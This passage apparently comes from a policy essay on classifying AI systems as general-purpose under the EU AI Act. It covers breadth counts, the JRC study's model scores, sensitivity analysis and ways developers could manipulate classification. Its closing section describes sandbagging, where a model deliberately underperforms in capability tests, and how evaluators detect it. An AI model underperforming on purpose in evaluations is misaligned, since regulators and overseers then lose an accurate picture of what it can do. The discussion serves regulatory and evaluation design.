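The opposing view is that a narrow system can't be trained for some kinds of work. *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020), by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, gives the example of running a company. The results of a chief executive's decisions may take years to appear, so a developer can't train a system on millions of examples. The system would have to apply skills it learned on other tasks. On this view, only a general learner can move into domains that nobody planned for, and it may do so after the regulator has finished testing it.

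Drexler's collection can also enter new domains, so the disagreement is partly about speed and control. If building a new specialist takes a month and requires a person's approval, a regulator has time to test it and a clear point at which to refuse it. The regulator loses both if the development services can build one in a minute without approval. A regulator worried about unplanned domains should therefore measure how quickly the whole product learns, including any part that builds new parts, and find out who has to approve an addition.

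Bundles are also easier to restrict. A regulator could order a company to remove the virology system from a bundle without affecting the translation system. In a general model, knowledge of virology might be spread across many parts, so it is harder to remove without harming other skills.

EU law currently treats the two designs differently for a less convincing reason. The AI Act defines a general-purpose AI system as one based on a general-purpose AI model. A product made of ten narrow models contains no such model, so it would seem to count as neither a general-purpose model nor a general-purpose system, however high its breadth count, though rules for particular high-risk uses could still apply. If the developer trained each model with 9 × 10²² FLOP, the total compute would be nine times the Commission's threshold of 10²³, but no single model would reach it. The Commission could close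 part of this gap by adding up the compute of models that a company sells behind one interface, but a general-purpose system would still have to be based on a general-purpose model.

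## Checking how far the verdict depends on the choices

A regulator who uses a breadth count must choose one list, grain, pass mark, set of weights and cut-off, even if other choices would be just as reasonable. The regulator can check how much the verdict depends on these choices by repeating the calculation with the alternatives. A group of outside experts did part of this check for the EU's definition of a general-purpose model, in a study that the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) published without endorsing.

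### Sorting 15 models under the EU definition

In *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) kept the four abilities they considered most relevant from Tolan and colleagues' list of 14: attention and search, comprehension and expression, conceptualisation (which includes learning and abstraction), and quantitative and logical reasoning. They scored comprehension and expression separately, and did the same for quantitative and logical reasoning, so each model has six scores. The scores come from the ADeLe test, where a model with an ability of 4 correctly answers half the questions at demand level 4.

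They then averaged each model's scores and compared the result with a threshold. The sizes in the table come from Zhou and colleagues, who tested the models.

| Model | Parameters | Arithmetic mean | Harmonic mean | Thresholds met (3.5, 4.0, 4.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | Not given | 5.33 | 5.19 | All three |
| OpenAI o1-mini | Not given | 4.44 | 4.40 | 3.5 and 4.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 4.40 | 4.34 | 3.5 and 4.0 |
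| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 4.13 | 4.09 | 3.5 and 4.0 |
| GPT-4o | Not given | 3.90 | 3.84 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 405 billion | 3.73 | 3.70 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 3.68 | 3.64 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 90 billion | 3.63 | 3.58 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 2.85 | 2.81 | None |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 11 billion | 2.63 | 2.60 | None |
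| Llama-3.2-3B | 3 billion | 2.35 | 2.32 | None |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Not given | 2.30 | 2.26 | None |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 billion | 1.61 | 1.56 | None |
| Davinci-002 | 175 billion | 0.90 | 0.77 | None |
| Babbage-002 | 1.3 billion | 0.57 | 0.43 | None |

Burden and colleagues tried 17 thresholds, from 1 to 5 in steps of 0.25. On the figures in their table, changing the mean would not alter any verdict at these thresholds. For example, eight models pass at 3.5, four at 4.0 and one at 4.5, whichever mean is used. The choice of mean can matter at thresholds in between. If a regulator picked a threshold at random between 3.0 and 4.5, there would be a 21% chance that the arithmetic and harmonic means would give different verdicts on one of the models.

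Burden and colleagues conclude that the arithmetic mean is a reasonable choice because it is the simplest. I agree for these 15 models, whose scores are fairly even, but all of them are language models and none is a specialist. A model that scored 5 on four abilities and 1 on the other two would have an arithmetic mean of 3.67 and a harmonic mean of 2.14, so it would meet a threshold of 3.5 with the arithmetic mean but not with the harmonic mean.

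#### GPT-4o at the threshold

Burden and colleagues say a threshold of 4.0 fits what regulators would expect of a "competent" model, and they give GPT-4o as an example of a model that people consider truly general and that meets this threshold. But GPT-4o's mean is 3.90, which is below 4.0. It would pass on all three means only if the threshold were 3.84 or lower.

The study also tried counting passes, requiring anywhere from one to all six of the scores to reach the threshold. The published means reveal something about how GPT-4o would do. The harmonic mean of a set of scores is lower than the arithmetic mean by roughly the variance of the scores divided by their arithmetic mean. GPT-4o's gap of 0.06 therefore implies a standard deviation of about

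√(0.06 × 3.90) = 0.48

GPT-4o's scores vary too much around 3.90 to all be below 4.0, so it passes if one score of at least 4.0 is enough and fails if all six are required. The 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model passes at 4.0 on its mean, but its scores also vary enough that at least one must be below 4.0, so it would fail if every score had to reach 4.0.

Burden and colleagues suggest, as one possible rule, requiring passes in three of the four domains, or a similar proportion, so that failing one domain doesn't disqualify an otherwise capable model. With a cut-off of three quarters, a model that fails both parts of quantitative and logical reasoning and passes everything else is general on the list of four domains, where it passes three, but narrow on the list of six, where it passes four.

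#### Why a small model ranks above a large one

The 14-billion-parameter model ranks above GPT-4o, which many people would find surprising. DeepSeek "distilled" it by training it on the output of a larger model that reasons at length before answering. Zhou and colleagues found that such reasoning models do clearly better on logical and quantitative questions, even at 7 billion parameters. They also found that very large models score high on knowledge, while small and distilled models score lower.

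The six scores in the JRC study include two for reasoning but none for ADeLe's five knowledge scales, which probably helps the distilled model. If the published means weight the six scores equally, the distilled model totals 24.78 and GPT-4o totals 23.40, a difference of 1.38. Adding the five knowledge scores would put GPT-4o ahead if it scored on average more than 1.38/5 = 0.28 levels higher on them. If knowledge were a single fifth domain beside the original four, GPT-4o would need to score more than 0.92 levels higher on it.

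There is a case for leaving knowledge out, since a model can look up facts but not the ability to reason. But the Act requires a model to perform tasks competently, and a model that knows little medicine will do many medical tasks badly if it can't search. Burden and colleagues accept that other selections may be defensible. They varied the mean, the threshold and the number of passes, but always used the same abilities. There are 1,001 ways to choose four abilities from 14, or 35 from only the seven broad abilities that ADeLe covers.

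Measurement error is a smaller concern, though it matters in close cases. For o1, Zhou and colleagues estimated verbal expression from 290 questions and attention from 1,996. The 95% intervals for success rates at a given level are about 12 percentage points wide for verbal expression and about 3 for attention. They point out that this width matters less than it seems, because they fit one curve to all levels. An error of a quarter of a level in verbal expression would change a mean of six scores by 0.04. That is less than the 0.10 by which GPT-4o misses the threshold, but almost enough to reverse the order of the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and Llama-3.2-90B.

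#### The conflict with the recital

Llama-3.2-1B is about the size at which recital 98 presumes a model is general, provided its developer trained it on enough data. Its mean of 1.61 is far below the range from 3.0 to 4.5 on which Burden and colleagues concentrate. A threshold low enough to include it would also include every other model in the table except Davinci-002 and Babbage-002, which also have more than a billion parameters. Davinci-002 has 175 billion and scores 0.90. Zhou and colleagues explain that it often repeats a question instead of answering it because its developer never trained it to follow instructions.

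All 11 models in the table with a stated size have at least a billion parameters, but only two of them pass the threshold of 4.0. A regulator who adopted it would exclude most of the models that the recital seems to include. This could count against the recital, which uses size as a rough guide, or against the threshold.

It is also unclear how strict the 4.0 pass mark is. Burden and colleagues propose testing people on the same questions and adjusting the scale so that only about one person in 1,000 could answer a level 3 question. If the current levels already matched that scale, a model passing at 4.0 would correctly answer half of the questions that only one person in 10,000 could answer. That seems far more than "competently" requires. Elsewhere they give a human-based score of 50% as an example of a pass mark, which could be much easier to reach.

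They recommend revising the threshold as models improve. The models in the table are old, and the best current ones would presumably easily pass a threshold of 4.5. But if regulators kept raising the threshold so that only leading models passed, a model could stop counting as general-purpose without changing. The AI Act uses the most advanced models as the standard for high-impact capabilities, but not for generality.

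#### Trading "task" against "wide range"

In a footnote, Burden and colleagues observe that the meanings of "tasks" and "wide range" depend on each other. A regulator could treat either whole domains or specific kinds of problem as tasks, and get the same effect by choosing a suitable meaning for "wide range".

This is true for any one system. If a system passes three of four areas but only four of 12 tasks, cut-offs of 70% for areas and 30% for tasks give the same verdict. It isn't always true for several systems at once. In the earlier 12-task example, system B passes more areas than system A if half the tasks in an area are enough to pass it, but A passes more tasks. Any task cut-off low enough to include B, which passes 33% of the tasks, also includes A, which passes 50%. The regulator could define "wide range" as passing in several areas, but that would mean counting areas again.

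### Trying many rules at once

People who build composite indicators, such as scores that rank countries by innovation, have long had to deal with arbitrary choices of this kind. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators*, which the OECD prepared with the Joint Research Centre (JRC) in 2008, gives them technical guidelines, and the JRC's *COIN Tool* implements many of these.

In an earlier report, the Joint Research Centre (2005) explored different ways of weighting and combining indicators, then tested the result with uncertainty and sensitivity analysis. Uncertainty analysis measures how much a result varies when the choices vary, and sensitivity analysis measures how much each choice contributes to that variation. A designer can apply both to a breadth count:

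1. List the defensible options for each choice, including some that would raise the count and some that would lower it.
2. Recalculate the verdict for every combination of options, or for a random sample if there are too many.
3. Report the share of combinations in which the verdict holds, both overall and for each option.
4. Drop each domain in turn and check whether the verdict changes.

The system from the start scores 88 in translation, 74 in contract review, 71 in programming, 52 in medical diagnosis and 45 in bookkeeping. The designer considers two lists of domains (this one, and one with route planning, which the system fails, instead of translation) and three ways of dividing them (keeping all five whole, splitting bookkeeping into three parts, or splitting programming into three parts). The designer also considers three pass marks, two sets of weights and two cut-offs, for a total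 of 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 72 combinations. Each part of a divided domain gets the same score as the whole and counts as a full domain.

| Choice | Share of combinations in which the system is general |
|---|---|
| List | With translation 36%, with route planning 19% |
| Grain | Five domains 29%, bookkeeping divided 4%, programming divided 50% |
| Pass mark | 50: 63%, 70: 21%, 75: 0% |
| Weights | Equal 33%, diagnosis and bookkeeping doubled 22% |
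| Cut-off | One half 36%, two thirds 19% |
| All 72 combinations | 28% |

The system counts as general in 20 of the 72 combinations. The pass mark affects the verdict most, followed by the grain, so the designer should spend more time justifying these two than arguing about weights.

The 28% depends on which options the designer includes, so it is not the probability that the system is general. If the designer drops the pass mark of 75 as too strict, the share rises to 20 out of 48, or 42%. Adding near-duplicate options would also distort the share, just as listing a domain several times distorts a breadth count. The designer should therefore fix the options before seeing results and ask someone else to review them.

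Weights can take any value, so a designer can't list every combination but can have a computer draw them at random. Suppose the designer uses the original five domains with a pass mark of 70 and a cut-off of one half, and treats all sets of weights that add up to 1 as equally likely. The system passes three domains and counts as general in 69% of draws. With 1,000 draws, the estimate would have a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points.

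Dropping one domain at a time shows whether a single domain decides the verdict. The system passes three of five equally weighted domains. If the designer drops one it passed, it still meets a cut-off of one half, with two passes out of four. With a cut-off of two thirds, the system is narrow, but dropping either domain it failed, diagnosis or bookkeeping, raises its score to 75% and makes it general. In the JRC study, if the mean covers six equally weighted scores, GPT-4o would meet a cut-off of 4.0 after dropping any ability on which it scored below 3.40.

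A law still needs one official rule, since a company has to know whether it has duties. Before adopting a rule, the regulator can run these checks to see which systems the rule would classify differently from most of the alternatives. After adopting it, the regulator could accept the official verdict where at least 90% of combinations agree with it, and order closer testing where they don't. The 90% threshold is also arbitrary, but it affects only which systems get closer testing.

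### What varying the choices did to a count of exposed workers

*Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) shows with real data how much such choices can matter. The study counted US workers whose occupations are exposed to AI, meaning that AI could at least halve the time many of their tasks take without lowering quality. Seven language models sorted the tasks in O\*NET's 18,796 pairs of occupations and tasks into three groups: those that a general AI system can speed up enough by itself; those that would also need extra software, deeper integration with a company's systems or image understanding; and those that AI can't speed up enough.

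A task scores 1 if AI can speed it up directly, 0 if it can't, and δ if it needs the additions. An occupation's exposure is the average of its task scores, weighted by the time workers spend on each task:

exposure = sum over tasks of (share of working time × task score)

The study counts workers as exposed if their occupation scores above 0.5. The parameter δ sets how much credit to give for something that would only work with additions. No data can determine this, so Mouchel and colleagues tried several values, and compared their index with a widely used one from 2023 that relies on labels from GPT-4. They also calculated their index with and without calibration, which adjusts the weight of each of the seven models so that the results better fit recorded use of Anthropic's Claude.

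| δ | 2023 index | New index, uncalibrated | New index, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 million | 13.9 million | 8.6 million |
| 0.25 | 10.5 million | 23.9 million | 16.8 million |
| 0.5 | 36.2 million | 39.0 million | 30.1 million |
| 0.75 | 61.5 million | 46.0 million | 38.0 million |
| 1 | 74.1 million | 48.7 million | 45.0 million |

Changing δ alone moves the 2023 index's count of exposed workers from 5.5 million to 74.1 million. The calibrated index counts more exposed workers than the 2023 index when δ is 0 or 0.25, but fewer when δ is 0.5 or higher.

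The counts also depended heavily on the information given to the models. In both versions in the table, the models were given news and research passages, facts about the workplace and instructions for breaking a task into steps. Without this context, and with δ at 0.5, the uncalibrated count rises from 39.0 million to 69.0 million and the calibrated count from 30.1 million to 49.9 million.

At every value of δ, both versions in the table matched recorded use of Claude across occupations more closely than the 2023 index did. The order of occupations was fairly stable when δ was at least 0.5, with a rank correlation of 0.92 between the calibrated index and the 2023 one. The correlation fell to 0.54 when δ was 0. As with the JRC's models, rankings depend less on these choices than absolute cut-offs do.

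The choices also affect who would benefit from a retraining programme. With δ at 0.5, 4.7% of the lowest-paid fifth of workers are in exposed occupations according to the 2023 index, but only 0.5% according to the calibrated one. Among the highest-paid fifth, the share rises from 34.2% to 38.4%, so a programme that used the calibrated index would spend more of its money on well-paid workers. Mouchel and colleagues attribute part of this shift to the calibration, because Claude's users mostly do office work, and they recommend the uncalibrated version for describing what AI can do.

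The study had no independent human check of the labels, so it shows how much the numbers change with the choices, but not which number is right. It recommends that anyone who uses such an index for policy state the choices, report the main results under the alternatives, and recalculate as AI changes. The same advice applies to breadth counts, which also require choosing a version of δ, in this case how much credit a system gets for a task it could do only with tools that nobody has connected to it yet.

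### Manipulation

The choices discussed so far were made in good faith, but if the label "general" brings duties, a developer whose system is near the cut-off has a reason to influence the count. Burden and colleagues list resistance to manipulation among their design goals and warn that developers could exploit small changes in performance near a threshold.

#### Lobbying over the list

The developer of a large model that scores better on knowledge than on reasoning would want to leave knowledge off the list of domains, to lower the model's average. The developer of a small reasoning model would want to include it for the same reason. Both could give respectable arguments, so a regulator can't simply ignore everyone with a stake in the result.

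A regulator can ask anyone who proposes a change to the list to explain how it serves the purpose of the count, then publish the proposal with its effect on the verdicts for known systems. People with no stake in the outcome should make the final decision. Burden and colleagues suggest publishing the threshold and the reasons for it, and a regulator could do the same for the list.

Drawing domains at random from a long list would make lobbying less worthwhile. If the regulator draws 20 domains from 200 for each round of tests, each domain has a 10% chance of appearing. But a system could pass in one round and fail in the next because of the draw, so the regulator would need to test all systems on the same domains and allow for this variation.

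#### Removing one ability

A developer could also weaken one ability until the system falls below the threshold. How far that ability must drop depends on the rule. Suppose a model scores 4.5 on all six abilities and the threshold is 4.0.

| Rule | How low one score must fall to escape |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | Below 1.50 |
| Geometric mean | Below 2.22 |
| Harmonic mean | Below 2.57 |
| Every score must pass | Below 4.00 |

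To keep a system from being classed as general under the arithmetic mean, a developer would have to ruin an ability that customers probably want. A slight weakness is enough if the rule requires every score to pass. Burden and colleagues recommend the geometric or harmonic mean to regulators who want to be more cautious about calling a model general, but these rules are also easier to evade. A regulator more worried about evasion should let strengths make up for weaknesses and set the cut-off well below what ordinary general systems achieve. If the cut-off is one half, for example, a system that passes 18 of 20 domains would have to start failing nine of those 18 to fall below it.

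Checking the verdict under many rules also helps, because removing just enough ability to get a system below the official threshold will often leave it general under other rules. The regulator can then test whether a little more training restores the missing ability, and count it as present if so. If the removal is real and lasting, the developer has made a less general system and arguably deserves the lighter treatment, unless the system is still dangerous enough to trigger a gate.

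#### Dividing a product

Suppose a company has a model that passes in all 20 domains and sells it as ten apps, each limited to two domains. Each app would score only 10%. Testing the model instead of the apps avoids this problem. EU law already supports this approach, since the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model applies "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market". Testing the model also covers cases such as the game AI Dungeon, which ran on GPT-3.

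The company might instead train ten separate models. Tests would correctly show that each one is narrow, so the regulator would have to count the domains that the company's products cover together. Combining everything a company sells would be unfair to a large firm that sells a translation tool and an unrelated chess program. A more reasonable rule would combine products only if customers can use them through one account or interface, or if the products can pass work to each other. Companies could respond by setting up separate subsidiaries, so the rule should depend on who controls the products rather than whose name is on them.

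#### Underperforming in tests

A developer loses less by having a system deliberately do badly in a test, or "sandbag", than by removing an ability, because the developer can still sell the ability. Burden and colleagues recommend giving tests in controlled environments with restricted access, fixing the settings and tools in advance, and including variations such as reworded questions. They also say that evaluators must make their datasets public, which is hard to reconcile with restricted access. An evaluator could do both by keeping current questions secret and publishing them after replacing them.

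An evaluator can sometimes detect sandbagging from the pattern of answers. A model's success rate should fall as questions get harder, so a model that fails easy law questions and answers difficult ones is probably sandbagging, or has a fault that needs explaining. A careful developer could avoid producing this pattern by making the model fail all questions above a chosen level of difficulty. The evaluator could then train the model further on law questions. If its score jumps after a few examples, it probably had the ability already.

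The regulator can also compare test results with what the company later sells. If a model fails the tests in law and the company then markets it to law firms, the regulator should test the released version and fine the company if it hid the ability during the first tests. Customers' own results are useful evidence because the company can't make the model perform badly for them without losing their business.
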